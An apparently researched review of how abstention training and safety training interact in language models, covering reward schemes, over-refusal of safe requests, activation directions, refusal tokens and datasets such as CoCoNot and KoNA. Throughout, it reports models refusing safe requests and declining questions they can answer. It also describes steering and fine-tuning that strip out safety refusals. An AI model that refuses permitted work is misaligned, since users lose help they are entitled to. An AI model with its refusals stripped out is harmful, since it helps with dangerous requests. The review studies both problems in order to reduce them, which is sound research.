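A common reward scheme gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, give 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, which lowers that threshold to 10%. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 for either a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty, so answering can never earn more than abstaining. The model still answered many questions, and the paper argues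 that keeping confident answers is the easiest way to raise the reward while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

Training may not reach these break-even points. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of replies to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. *TruthRL* (2025) found that abstention kept rising on questions where the group contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell where at least one reply was correct. The mix of questions therefore affects how often the model abstains, as it does in supervised fine-tuning. According to *KARL* (2026), early in training, when groups with no correct reply are common, the model may learn to abstain so often that every reply in a group is an abstention. All the replies then earn the same reward, so training no longer pushes the model back towards answering.

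Training with rewards can work well on trivia. In one version of Wang and colleagues' training, Qwen3-4B's correct answers on TriviaQA rose from 34% to 45% and its wrong answers fell from 66% to 29%, leaving about 26% of questions unanswered. Because these are net figures, the model may still have stopped correctly answering some questions it used to get right. In another model they trained, errors fell quickly, but accuracy began to climb steadily only later, so a developer who stops training early may get most of the added caution but little of the gain in accuracy.

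Tests for side effects can hide over-abstention. *Train for Truth* allows abstention when it measures hallucination but requires an answer when it measures general usefulness. A model that declined half the questions it knew when allowed to would lose nothing on the usefulness test. Wang and colleagues' benchmarks cover unanswerable questions, trivia, competition maths and long factual answers, so they can't show whether the model's treatment of safe or harmful requests changed.

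### Abstention as a transferable skill

Zhang and colleagues argue that R-Tuning teaches a "meta-skill", an ability to decline that isn't tied to one task. They tested R-Tuning models on three sets of unanswerable questions, many of which contain false premises or invented concepts. The models expressed uncertainty about 87% to 99% of them. Models with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains them to always answer, declined 1% to 35% of the questions, even though the prompt told them they could decline.

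A model that was unsure about everything would score 100% on that test. Zhang and colleagues' other evidence is more informative because it includes questions the models could answer. They ranked each model's answers by confidence and measured how well the ranking put correct answers above wrong ones. On subjects not in the training data, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. It won both comparisons for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, by at least 10 points.

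Li and Gu (2026) report a more extreme case of transfer in *AbstentionOPSD*, where they trained reasoning models on a single question. The question asks for the cost of a payphone call but leaves out the opening rate. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model, prompted to answer if the information is sufficient and abstain if it isn't. The student copy doesn't get this prompt. The student writes 32 replies per step, and training moves its probability for each next token towards the teacher's. This is distillation rather than reinforcement learning, since no reply earns a reward.

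After ten training steps, Qwen3-4B correctly abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and science, up from 47.0%. On graduate-level science questions, its abstention rate nearly tripled to 72.5%. The improvement disappeared when the researchers restored the missing payphone rate and trained on the answerable version instead, so the gain depended on the missing information and not on practice with payphone problems.

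After "I don't know" training, the model did slightly worse on answerable questions. False abstention rose from 0% to 3.2%, and the share it answered correctly fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. Training on 1,120 mixed questions raised false abstention to only 0.9%, but it also produced less of the intended abstention. With two other single training questions, false abstention reached 6.5% and 6.8%.

Transfer is useful if the model has learned to detect when it lacks an answer, but harmful if it has learned to decline more readily in general, because it could then refuse safe requests too. Zhang and colleagues' experiments were unlikely to reveal this harm because they started from pretrained models without harmlessness training, which had little tendency to refuse that new training could strengthen.

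### Refusals of safe requests

The most reassuring evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who did start from a chat model. They tested it and two trained copies on 1,320 requests for tasks such as summarising, rewriting, coding and creative writing, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10. The original averaged 8.62, the CONFIDENCE-VERB copy 8.61 and the MULTISAMPLE copy 8.56. Coding ratings fell more, from 6.11 to about 5.7 for both copies, but a second judge model's ratings changed little.

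They also gave each copy 700 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies and had GPT-4o judge the results.

| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Controversial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 666 | 0 | 34 |
| CONFIDENCE-VERB | 662 | 0 | 38 |
| MULTISAMPLE | 669 | 0 | 31 |

The "I don't know" training did not make the model noticeably more willing to help with harmful requests. The test can't detect over-refusal, because it counts refusals as safe. It also can't show an improvement in safety refusal, because the original model gave no unsafe replies.

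These results seem hard to reconcile with those of Son and colleagues, whose "I don't know" training raised Llama's refusals of XSTest's safe prompts by 33 percentage points. The choice of test could explain much of the difference, because general helpfulness sets contain few requests that sound dangerous. If refusals had risen by 33 points across all 1,320 of Yang and colleagues' requests, and each refusal had cut a rating from about 8.6 to 1, the average would have fallen by 2.5 points. If only 2% of the requests were borderline and refusals rose by 33 points on those alone, the copy would refuse about nine more requests and its average would fall by 0.05, close to the 0.06 drop for MULTISAMPLE.

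A smaller study suggests the opposite of what Son and colleagues found. Li and Gu tested their one-question method on 64 harmful and 64 benign requests and report that it preserved safety refusal. If the benign requests were borderline ones like XSTest's, even 64 would be enough to show a 33-point rise in refusals, though they could easily miss a five-point rise. If they were ordinary requests, the test provides little evidence about over-refusal.

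*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports another encouraging result, for models that handle images as well as text. Supervised fine-tuning and one form of preference training raised refusal rates to between 84% and 95% in one test condition. The researchers detected no false refusals on a benign control set, but the models sometimes declined and answered in the same reply, so a high refusal rate did not mean they always withheld an answer.

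The prompt may also explain part of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues trained their models with an instruction that allowed them to decline, then left it out of the helpfulness test. Wang and colleagues found that their models stopped declining when the test prompt lacked such an instruction. A helpfulness test without the instruction may therefore miss reluctance that would appear in a product whose system prompt includes it.

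The amount of "I don't know" data also differed. According to Yang and colleagues, the model was unlikely to know the answers to about a quarter of their training questions. Son and colleagues' data may have had a much larger share of "I don't know" examples, if they kept CRaFT's four-to-one ratio. Running XSTest on copies of a model trained at each ratio, with and without the instruction that allows declining, would show how much each factor contributes.

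## Finding the cause when both kinds of declining move together

In Son and colleagues' experiment, harmlessness training made all three models decline more trivia questions, and "I don't know" training made two of the three refuse more safe requests. This spillover could have at least three causes, and each needs a different fix.

One possible cause is that safety refusals and abstentions often open with the same words, such as "I'm sorry, but". Training that makes this opening more likely in one kind of reply may make it more likely in the other. If so, spillover should shrink when the training examples for the two kinds of reply open differently, even if the number of examples stays the same.

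The balance of the training data could also be the cause. A model that mostly sees examples of declining may learn to decline more often, whatever the request. If so, spillover should grow with the share of these examples, regardless of their wording, and adding examples in which the model answers should reduce it.

Finally, the model may use some of the same internal mechanisms to decline for either reason. If so, spillover should persist even when the two kinds of declining are worded differently and the training data is balanced. Altering the shared mechanisms directly, without any training, should also affect both kinds.

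These causes can work together. For example, unbalanced data might strengthen a shared internal signal, which might then make "sorry" a more likely first word.

### Shared opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) presented early evidence that safety training acts mainly on the start of a reply, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, 96% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions when it wrote the whole reply itself, but to only 2% when the researchers began the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining had already taught the model how a sentence with that opening usually continues. Safety training can therefore work by making the opening likely and changing little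 else.

To check whether it does work this way, the researchers compared the chat model with the pretrained one at each position k in a set of harmful answers:

Dₖ = Σ P_chat(t) ln [P_chat(t) ÷ P_base(t)].

The sum runs over every token t that could come next, given the prompt and the answer so far. D is zero where the two models assign the same probabilities. D was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that this is because people rarely write training examples that start to comply and then refuse, so training has little effect on what happens after a compliant opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that the training signal is concentrated on the early tokens of the answer and decays after them.

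The two kinds of declining could be linked because they can begin with the same words. "I'm sorry, but I" can continue with either "can't help with that" or "don't know who wrote it". Suppose "I don't know" training makes "I'm sorry" slightly more likely after many kinds of prompt. When a user asks how to kill a Python process, the model may already be close to apologising, and this small increase could be enough to make it do so. Its earlier safety training would then lead it to continue with a refusal. This would explain how training a model only to admit ignorance could make it refuse safe requests on safety grounds.

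The wording of training replies clearly affects over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* moved the stock phrase from the beginning of each training reply to the end, which raised a Llama model's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 39% to 60% with the same number of safety examples. But a shared apology poorly explains why models declined more trivia questions after harmlessness training in Son and colleagues' experiment, because the replies in their safety data, FalseReject, mostly give helpful answers.

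The effect on the first tokens also depends on the format of the reply. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request and records a decision before it responds. The changes from training were spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision. The 2024 finding may therefore be a poor guide to models that reason at length before they reply.

### A general tendency to decline

Some results fit the idea that the amount of declining in the training data matters. For example, Meta's researchers saw more false refusals as they added safety data to Llama 2's training. But the effect of an "I don't know" example also depends on which other questions it affects.

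*GRAIT* (2025) estimates this from gradients. The gradient of a training example describes how changing each weight would change the model's error on that example. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also makes the target reply to the other more likely. The method scores each "I don't know" example x as

s(x) = g(x) · (g_unknown − g_known),

where g(x) is the example's own gradient. The other two terms are average gradients for teaching the model to say "I don't know", first to questions it can't answer and then to questions it can. A high score means that the example encourages abstention mainly where it belongs, and *GRAIT* gives such examples more weight in training. A developer could adapt the score to study spillover by replacing the known questions with safe requests that sound alarming. Low scores would then point to the "I don't know" examples most likely to cause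 over-refusal.

The FalseReject results are also a problem for this explanation. Training on its helpful answers should make a model less inclined to decline. Llama and Qwen did refuse fewer safe requests afterward, but they also declined more trivia questions. A single tendency to decline can't rise and fall at the same time, so something more specific must have changed, unless the length limit on replies caused the rise on trivia.

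### Looking for shared machinery

As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Llama-3-8B uses 4,096 numbers per token, so each activation is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. To find a signal associated with declining, researchers subtract one average from another:

d = average activation for prompts to decline − average activation for prompts to answer.

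The result is a direction in that space. Researchers can calculate one direction for knowledge abstention and another for safety refusal, then measure their overlap as the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space with so many dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to 0.

A difference of averages reflects every way the two sets of prompts differ, including their topics. Son and colleagues therefore wrote 213 matched sets of four prompts. One set has two questions a model should decline, about finding the phone numbers of a fictional character and a real person, and two it should answer, about finding those of the Library of Congress and an apartment building's management office. They kept only the sets on which all six of their models behaved as intended. The models were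 three original chat models and a copy of each given knowledge training and then safety training.

The knowledge and safety directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Son and colleagues also report that the component common to both directions has a length of 0.92 to 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. This length follows from the cosine, so it is not stronger evidence of similarity, even though the numbers are higher. For two directions of length 1 with cosine c, the common component has length √((1 + c) ÷ 2), which gives 0.92 when c is 0.70. Two directions at right angles, with a cosine of 0, would still have a common component of length 0.71.

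In the final layer of the trained Llama, the common component made words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to declining and then specifies the reason in its last layers.

The activations came from the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins, and only from prompts that the models declined. Part of the overlap may therefore reflect an apology that is about to start, in which case shared machinery and shared opening words are partly the same explanation. The opening words probably don't account for all of the overlap, since it peaked between a quarter and halfway through the layers, well before the final choice of a word.

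Son and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their matched controls correctly classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts. One trained on the knowledge prompts correctly classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers take this to mean that safety refusal relies more heavily on the shared component.

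The test prompts may also have caused this asymmetry. The knowledge prompts were easier to classify. Classifiers trained and tested on them were about 95% accurate, compared with 82% to 86% for the safety prompts. A classifier trained on the knowledge prompts could have learned to detect invented names, which wouldn't help with requests about real people. Accuracy also depends on the classifier's cutoff, so a classifier with low accuracy may still have ranked the prompts well.

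### Why measurements of the overlap disagree

In November 2026, Itai and colleagues compared three causes of declining: missing knowledge, conflict with human values, and ambiguity, as when someone asks for the release date of the film *Casino Royale* without saying which version. In Qwen3-4B, the knowledge and values directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.19. The ambiguity direction had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the knowledge direction and 0.09 with the values direction.

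Other researchers have found overlap ranging from moderate to almost none. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 categories of noncompliance and over-refusal. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) studied impossible maths and code questions, such as evaluating an undefined cotangent. *Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan) compared safety refusal with abstention due to missing knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B.

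| Study | Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Knowledge and safety, with matched topics and wording | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Lim and colleagues | Unanswerable questions and harmful requests | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Joad and colleagues | Pairs from 11 categories | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Itai and colleagues | Invented names and harmful instructions | 0.19 |
| Du and Hu | Impossible questions and harmful requests | 0.09 on average |
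| Aaliyan | Missing knowledge and harmful requests | 0.05 on average |

Much of this disagreement probably comes from the methods. Son and colleagues report the layer with the highest overlap, while Aaliyan reports an average over all layers, the highest of which reached 0.18. Son and colleagues also used the same topics and sentence patterns for both kinds of declining, whereas Itai and colleagues used trivia questions for knowledge and instructions for safety. Itai and colleagues mainly tested Qwen3-4B in a mode that reasons before replying, so the last token of the prompt may come long before the model settles on declining.

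Du and Hu show how much the prompts themselves can add to the cosine similarity. Their average was 0.24 before they removed the variation that answerable prompts have in common, such as topic and format, and 0.09 afterwards. Their direction is also not quite a measure of declining, because it separates the model's activations on impossible questions from those on answerable ones whether or not the model declines. The models often answered the impossible questions.

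Joad and colleagues also subtracted the same set of benign prompts as a baseline from most of their categories, which creates overlap by itself. If the averages for two categories and the baseline were equally far from a common centre, in directions at right angles to one another, subtracting the baseline from both categories would give a cosine of exactly 0.5. Their typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 are therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The clusters they found are more informative, with safety categories resembling one another more than they resemble requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

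### What happens when researchers alter the signals

Changing a model's activations as it runs gives more direct evidence than a cosine. When Joad and colleagues strengthened any one of their directions, the models refused more requests, both harmful and benign, though the style of refusal varied. At the strengths they report, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything, which would hide many differences between the directions. Removing the safety direction was more revealing because it eliminated most safety refusals while the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unsupported and similar requests.

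Itai and colleagues found that knowledge and safety affected each other. For example, Qwen3-4B expressed doubt about who played an invented character in the film *When We First Met*, but named a nonexistent actress after the researchers weakened the safety direction. Weakening the ambiguity direction reduced knowledge abstention but barely affected safety refusal. Aaliyan, by contrast, removed most of a Llama model's safety refusals without reducing its abstentions.

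Lim and colleagues tested whether suppressing abstention also weakens the refusal of harmful requests, the effect that matters most for safety. They built an abstention direction entirely from harmless questions that had missing evidence, false premises or no solution. This direction was distinct from the safety direction, and strengthening each one produced different explanations for declining. Yet suppressing abstention did weaken the refusal of harmful requests in all three of their main models. Removing the abstention direction's overlap with the safety direction reduced this effect in two models but did not eliminate it in any.

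The overlap therefore explains only part of the connection. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* warns that two directions can be at right angles and still affect each other when someone intervenes on one of them. A developer who measures a low cosine similarity still needs to test the model on harmful requests after changing how it abstains.

### How far this explains spillover from training

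These interventions alter a model's activations while its weights stay fixed, and training a model to decline may never produce the same changes. The results make it plausible that spillover from training occurs through shared mechanisms, but they can't show that it does.

Son and colleagues found that Llama refused far more safe prompts when knowledge training came last than when safety training did. But the asymmetry between the classifiers was almost the same in both copies and in the original model, so this measure didn't detect whatever caused the large difference in behaviour.

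The asymmetry doesn't predict the direction of spillover either. If it carried over to training, harmlessness training should affect abstention more than "I don't know" training affects safety refusal. In Llama, the rise in refusals of safe prompts was about twice the rise in declined TriviaQA questions. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results don't show the expected pattern.

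A better approach is to follow the internal signals through training, as Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 copies fine-tuned on ordinary data. At the last token of the request, the classifiers worked as well as before in every copy, even those that had begun to comply with most harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in copies whose refusals had weakened noticeably, compared with 87% in the others.

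This result shows that training can change whether a model declines without damaging the information that should guide that decision. It isn't direct evidence about spillover, because the training reduced safety refusal and the researchers didn't measure abstention.

The same method could test the explanations for spillover. An experimenter would train one classifier on harmful and harmless requests and another on answerable and unanswerable questions, both from the starting checkpoint, then apply them to copies of the model given each kind of training. Suppose harmlessness training makes a model decline trivia questions it can answer. If the second classifier labels those questions unanswerable just before the reply but not at the end of the question, the training has probably changed the decision to answer. If it already labels them unanswerable at the end of the question, the training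 has changed how the model represents the question.

Researchers could train further copies of the model, changing the opening words of the training replies in some and the share of declining examples in others, while holding the other factor fixed. If the spillover persisted under both changes, that would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism than high cosine similarity.

The experiment would also need a classifier for something unrelated to declining. Cao and colleagues used one that separated long requests from short ones. Just before the reply, its median separation fell to 72% of the original in fine-tuned copies that kept their refusals and to 58% in those that didn't, so fine-tuning on any data causes part of the shift at that point.

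## Building a training set that covers unsafe, unsupported and unanswerable requests

Researchers have not yet separated the possible causes of spillover, but developers can act on most of them through the training data. They choose which reasons for declining to cover, how many similar requests to include with answers, and how the replies begin. Much of the public evidence on these choices comes from studies that trained models on CoCoNot, a noncompliance dataset also used to train Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

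### The five categories in CoCoNot

CoCoNot divides requests that a model should not simply comply with into five categories and 26 subcategories.

| Category | Why the model should not comply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Complying could do harm | A tutorial on picking a front door lock |
| Incomplete | The request lacks something needed to answer it | The release date of *Casino Royale*, without saying which version |
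| Indeterminate | Nobody can give a settled answer | Whether free will exists |
| Unsupported | The model lacks the necessary ability or access | A summary of a web page, from a model that cannot open links |
| Humanizing | The request treats the model as a person | What the model dreamed about last night |

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) report that the training data has about 10,000 examples that a model should decline and about 1,000 contrast examples. The test set has 1,000 prompts that a model should decline and 379 that it should answer. The contrast examples come as preference data, but Jain and colleagues used them for supervised fine-tuning.

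The unsafe category trains safety refusal, and the incomplete and indeterminate categories train knowledge abstention. The unsupported category includes both questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer, such as those about events after its training data ends, and tasks it lacks the ability to do, such as opening a link. Humanizing requests fit neither safety refusal nor knowledge abstention.

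CoCoNot's labels are the same for every model, so they can't teach a model which particular facts it doesn't know. Teaching that still requires data built for the specific model, as in R-Tuning. CoCoNot's date-related examples also become outdated, like some of AbstentionBench's questions, and would teach a newer model to decline questions it can answer.

### How contrast examples limit the damage

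Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained version of Llama-3 8B on UltraChat, a set of general conversations. With UltraChat alone, the model wrongly declined 1.3% of the 379 answerable test prompts. When they added CoCoNot's examples of requests to decline, it declined 31.8%. Adding the contrast examples cut the rate to 18.2%, and category tokens, described below, cut it to 11.6%.

So the contrast examples removed nearly half of the increase, although the training set had only one of them for every ten examples of requests to decline. The benefit may be smaller on other prompts, because the test prompts come from the same dataset and probably resemble the training examples. The 31.8% also overstates the harm to everyday use, because these prompts are designed to resemble requests that a model should decline, and most requests don't.

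Jain and colleagues built a second, more balanced dataset, limited to questions about dates and recent events. They gave a larger model, Llama-3 70B, news articles published after its training data ended and had it write questions that the model being trained should decline. They then used older articles to produce dated questions that the model being trained should answer. This gave them 2,000 examples of each type. The test combined 200 new, human-checked questions about dates with TriviaQA questions and requests from the rest of CoCoNot.

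Adding as few as 200 refusals of date-related questions to the training set made the model decline more TriviaQA questions and more requests in CoCoNot's other categories. Adding an equal number of contrast examples limited this spread of refusals.

This mix of welcome and unwelcome changes supports the idea that imbalanced training data causes some spillover, but doesn't prove it. Contrast examples change the balance, but they also show the model the boundary between events it has data on and events it doesn't. Adding 200 answered questions on unrelated subjects would show how much of the benefit comes from balance alone.

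### A token that comes before the reply

Jain and colleagues' other method puts a special token at the start of every reply during training, one for refusals and another for ordinary answers. The model learns to predict this token first and then write a reply that matches it, which makes the decision to decline explicit.

After training, the probability p that the model gives to the refusal token can serve as a score for how strongly it leans towards declining. The developer chooses a threshold T between 0 and 1, and the system starts the reply with the refusal token whenever

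p > T.

Lowering the threshold T makes the model decline more often, and raising it makes the model answer more often, without further training. In the paper's example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. The model corrects the user and names H. G. Wells as the author when the threshold is low, but replies that Orwell wrote the book in 1952 when it is high.

A single threshold has limits when a model declines for several reasons. Suppose that a model gives these probabilities to the first token of its reply. (The numbers are invented.)

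| Request | Unsafe token | Incomplete token | Other refusal tokens | Answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did Orwell write *The Invisible Man*? | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| How do I kill a Python process? | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

With only one refusal token, the model might give it a probability of 0.35 for the Orwell question and 0.36 for the Python question. Any threshold low enough to make the model correct the Orwell question's false premise would also make it wrongly refuse the Python question.

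Separate tokens for each category solve the problem. Jain and colleagues describe a method called category thresholding, in which the developer selects the categories to control and sets a threshold. If the most probable refusal token belongs to a selected category and its probability exceeds the threshold, the system uses that token. Otherwise it uses the most probable token overall. Suppose the developer selects only the incomplete category and sets the threshold at 0.25. The Orwell question gets the incomplete token, since 0.30 is above 0.25. The Python question gets the answer token, because its most probable refusal token is for unsafe requests, which the developer did not select.

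Another scheme adds up all the refusal probabilities and compares the total with the threshold, which brings back the difficulty with the Python question. Developers can also add a constant b to a refusal token's raw score before the model converts its scores into probabilities. The new probability is

p′ = p·eᵇ ÷ (1 − p + p·eᵇ),

so a b of 1 would raise a probability of 0.35 to 0.59.

Jain and colleagues tested how independent the categories were by blocking one category's token at a time. The model then declined fewer requests in that category, with little effect on most of the others. Humanizing requests were the exception because they often fit more than one category, so the model could still decline them under another token.

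Even without a tuned threshold, the tokens raised F1, which reflects both missed and mistaken refusals, so the model had not simply become more willing to answer everything. One possible reason is that each kind of declining now starts differently. If shared opening words cause spillover, separate category tokens should reduce it, and the fall from 18.2% to 11.6% is consistent with that. But the tokens also teach the model to identify the reason for declining, which could help by itself. Using several interchangeable tokens for all refusals would test these explanations better than giving each category its own meaningless token, which would still label the category.

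The method has some practical drawbacks. The probabilities are not necessarily well calibrated, so a developer has to try several thresholds on labelled prompts and keep other prompts for the final test. A refusal token makes a refusal very likely but doesn't guarantee one, so Jain and colleagues had a separate model judge the full replies. In their early trials with DPO, the model still needed supervised fine-tuning first to learn the intended refusals.

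### Giving reasons without a stock refusal

*Refuse without Refusal* separated the effects of the two parts of a typical safety refusal, the stock phrase and the reason. The researchers had a language model rewrite the refusals to 256 harmful prompts, each as one stock phrase followed by at least two sentences of reasons. They then made versions with only the phrase or only the reasons, mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions, and fine-tuned four pretrained models on each mixture. Starting from pretrained models kept earlier safety training from obscuring the differences.

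A model trained only on reasons still declines harmful requests. When asked how to blow up a house, it gives no instructions and replies that doing so is illegal and dangerous. It does explain how to blow up a balloon, which the model trained on both phrases and reasons refuses to do.

The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with. Lower is better in the first two columns, which cover harmful requests, and higher is better in the last two, which cover safe requests that sound alarming.

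| Safety replies in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest (safe part) | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reasons | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Stock phrase only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Reasons only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Reasons only, naming the request | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |
| Reasons only, in general terms | 3 | 2 | 66 | 60 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 2 | 4 | 44 | 46 |
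| One of 15 refusal phrases, then reasons | 2 | 2 | 55 | 55 |

Removing the stock phrase raised compliance with XSTest's safe prompts by 32 percentage points in one model and by 24 to 28 points in the other three. Reasons that named the request, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", also worked better than general ones, such as "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal".

The loss of safety seems small. Compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6%, or from 0% to 2% with GPT-5.1 as the judge. On four tests that include attempts to get around a model's safeguards, harmful compliance averaged 20% with reasons only and 21% with phrases and reasons.

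Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every safety reply removed most of the benefit, even though the phrase contains no refusal. Varying the refusal phrase restored some of it. Much of the harm therefore comes from repeating the same opening, whatever the wording. The researchers suggest that the model learns to connect a repeated opening with superficial features of the prompts, such as the word "kill".

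They tested this by adding the stock phrase only to replies to prompts that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with safe requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with those containing "drug" or "steal" didn't change. The results for "money" are less clear, because compliance with safe requests containing it fell from 60% to 36% when the phrase accompanied that word, but also fell to 42% when the phrase accompanied any of the other four. With only 50 test prompts per word, that's a difference of three prompts.

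The length of the replies doesn't explain the main result. When the researchers cut each set of reasons to its first sentence, the replies were nearly as short as the stock phrases, but the models still complied with far more safe requests than models trained on those phrases.

"I don't know" training data are often just as repetitive. R-Tuning-R draws its abstentions from 16 stock phrases, and many other methods use a single phrase. Replacing these with specific reasons might reduce over-abstention, but the study tested only safety refusals. Specific reasons are also riskier for knowledge abstention. A safety refusal can explain why counterfeiting is illegal, but a model that doesn't recognise a novel may not know whether the title is invented or obscure. Training it to give a confident reason could lead it to state a false reason in place of a false answer.

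### Whether the refusals last

Wording may also affect how well refusals survive later training. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared fixed refusals with replies that explain what is harmful about the particular request and respond accordingly. They suspected that models learn a fixed refusal as an isolated habit. A model trained to answer harmful prompts with one fixed refusal learned it within about 100 steps, as fast as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence. The fixed refusal also produced a gradient about eight times as large as the request-specific replies did, which suggests that training had to change the model's existing way of writing much more.

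In the main test, Llama-3-8B was trained on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then on another 10,000 harmless instructions. After the first stage, the version trained to give fixed refusals gave harmful replies to 42% of AdvBench's prompts, compared with 35% for the version trained to give request-specific replies. After the second stage, the figures were 80% and 61%. Training on request-specific replies held up better, but neither version was safe by the end.

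In another test, the later training was on grade-school maths. Afterwards, the model with fixed refusals refused 16% of AdvBench's prompts, down from 61%, while the model with specific replies refused 34%, down from 68%. Developers who train in stages therefore have a reason to care about how refusals are worded, even if their model shows little over-refusal at first.

Unlike *Refuse without Refusal*, this study found no reduction in over-refusal. The model refused 9.2% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on fixed refusals and 9.6% after training on specific replies. It refused about 76% of the unsafe prompts in both cases.

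The training data may explain the difference. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues used nine harmless instructions for every harmful one, compared with four in *Refuse without Refusal*. They took both kinds from the same dataset, BeaverTails, so many of the harmless instructions may have worked as contrast examples. They also chose each fixed refusal at random from a list, so the refusals didn't all begin the same way. Over-refusal was already below 10%, which left little room for better wording to reduce it. If this explanation is right, wording matters most when a developer has few contrast examples.

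### Requests that are only partly unacceptable

In the examples so far, the assistant either answers or declines the whole request, but real requests often combine parts it should answer with parts it should decline. Someone might show an assistant a photograph of a barber and ask it to describe the tool in use and then perform the shave. The assistant should describe the tool and decline to perform the shave.

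*Knowing What Not to Answer* introduced KoNA, a dataset of unsafe, unsupported and unanswerable requests for models that handle images and text. Its five categories are false premises, details that the image doesn't show clearly, facts that no image could establish, tasks that the model can't perform, and unsafe requests. Each of its 3,100 entries has three versions. The first contains only the part to decline, and the second adds a part to answer. The third is a close contrast to the second because it keeps the same structure but changes the request so that the model can answer all of it.

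Current models did worse on the mixed version. GPT-5 corrected 63% of false premises when they appeared alone but handled only 14% of the mixed requests correctly. It did much better on unsafe requests, scoring 95% when they appeared alone and 91% when they were mixed. A false premise is easy to overlook when the user is asking about something else. For example, a user might ask what is in front of "the four elephants" when the picture shows a different number.

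The researchers fine-tuned two small models, mainly on mixed requests. The table shows accuracy in percent at each stage.

| Training | InternVL3-2B, mixed | InternVL3-2B, fully answerable | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, mixed | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fully answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 77 | 11 | 73 |
| Fine-tuning without fully answerable requests | 89 | 38 | 90 | 53 |
| Fine-tuning with fully answerable requests | 88 | 60 | 86 | 64 |
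| The same, then reinforcement learning | 90 | 70 | 87 | 71 |

InternVL's accuracy on fully answerable requests fell by half when the training data included none, even though every mixed request had a part to answer. Training on partial answers evidently didn't teach the model that some requests need no refusal. Only 100 of the 1,200 examples in the full fine-tuning set were fully answerable, but including them recovered more than half of InternVL's lost accuracy and lowered its score on mixed requests by about one point.

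The last stage used 80 mixed and 20 fully answerable requests. On a mixed request, a reply scored 0 if it mishandled the part it should have declined, 0.7 if it handled that part correctly but got the other part wrong, and 1 if it got both right. This stage recovered much of the remaining loss. After training, the InternVL model refused 4% of the requests in MOSSBench, a set of safe requests that look harmful, up from 1%.

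Some faults remained. In a reply to the barber request, a trained model described the razor and correctly said it couldn't perform a shave, but it extended that refusal to step-by-step guidance, which it could have written.

Larger models may need less training of this kind. Explicit instructions on when to correct, abstain or refuse raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy on mixed requests from 34% to 79% and GPT-5's from 42% to 60%, but did little for the smallest models.

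### What open training recipes include

The studies above use small, specialised datasets, but developers of general assistants mix such data with far more material on other skills. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the open Tülu 3 models, lists 939,344 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. Of these, 10,983 (1.2%) come from CoCoNot, and 50,000 each come from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two safety datasets with both harmful and harmless prompts. Together, the three datasets make up about 12% of the mixture.

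The developers trained another copy of the 8-billion-parameter model without these three datasets. It averaged 74.7 on six safety tests, compared with 93.1 for the model trained on the full mixture. On PopQA, a test of factual questions, it scored 29.5 and the full-mixture model scored 29.3. The developers conclude that the safety data are largely independent of the other skills. They also report that contrast examples such as CoCoNot's helped prevent over-refusal.

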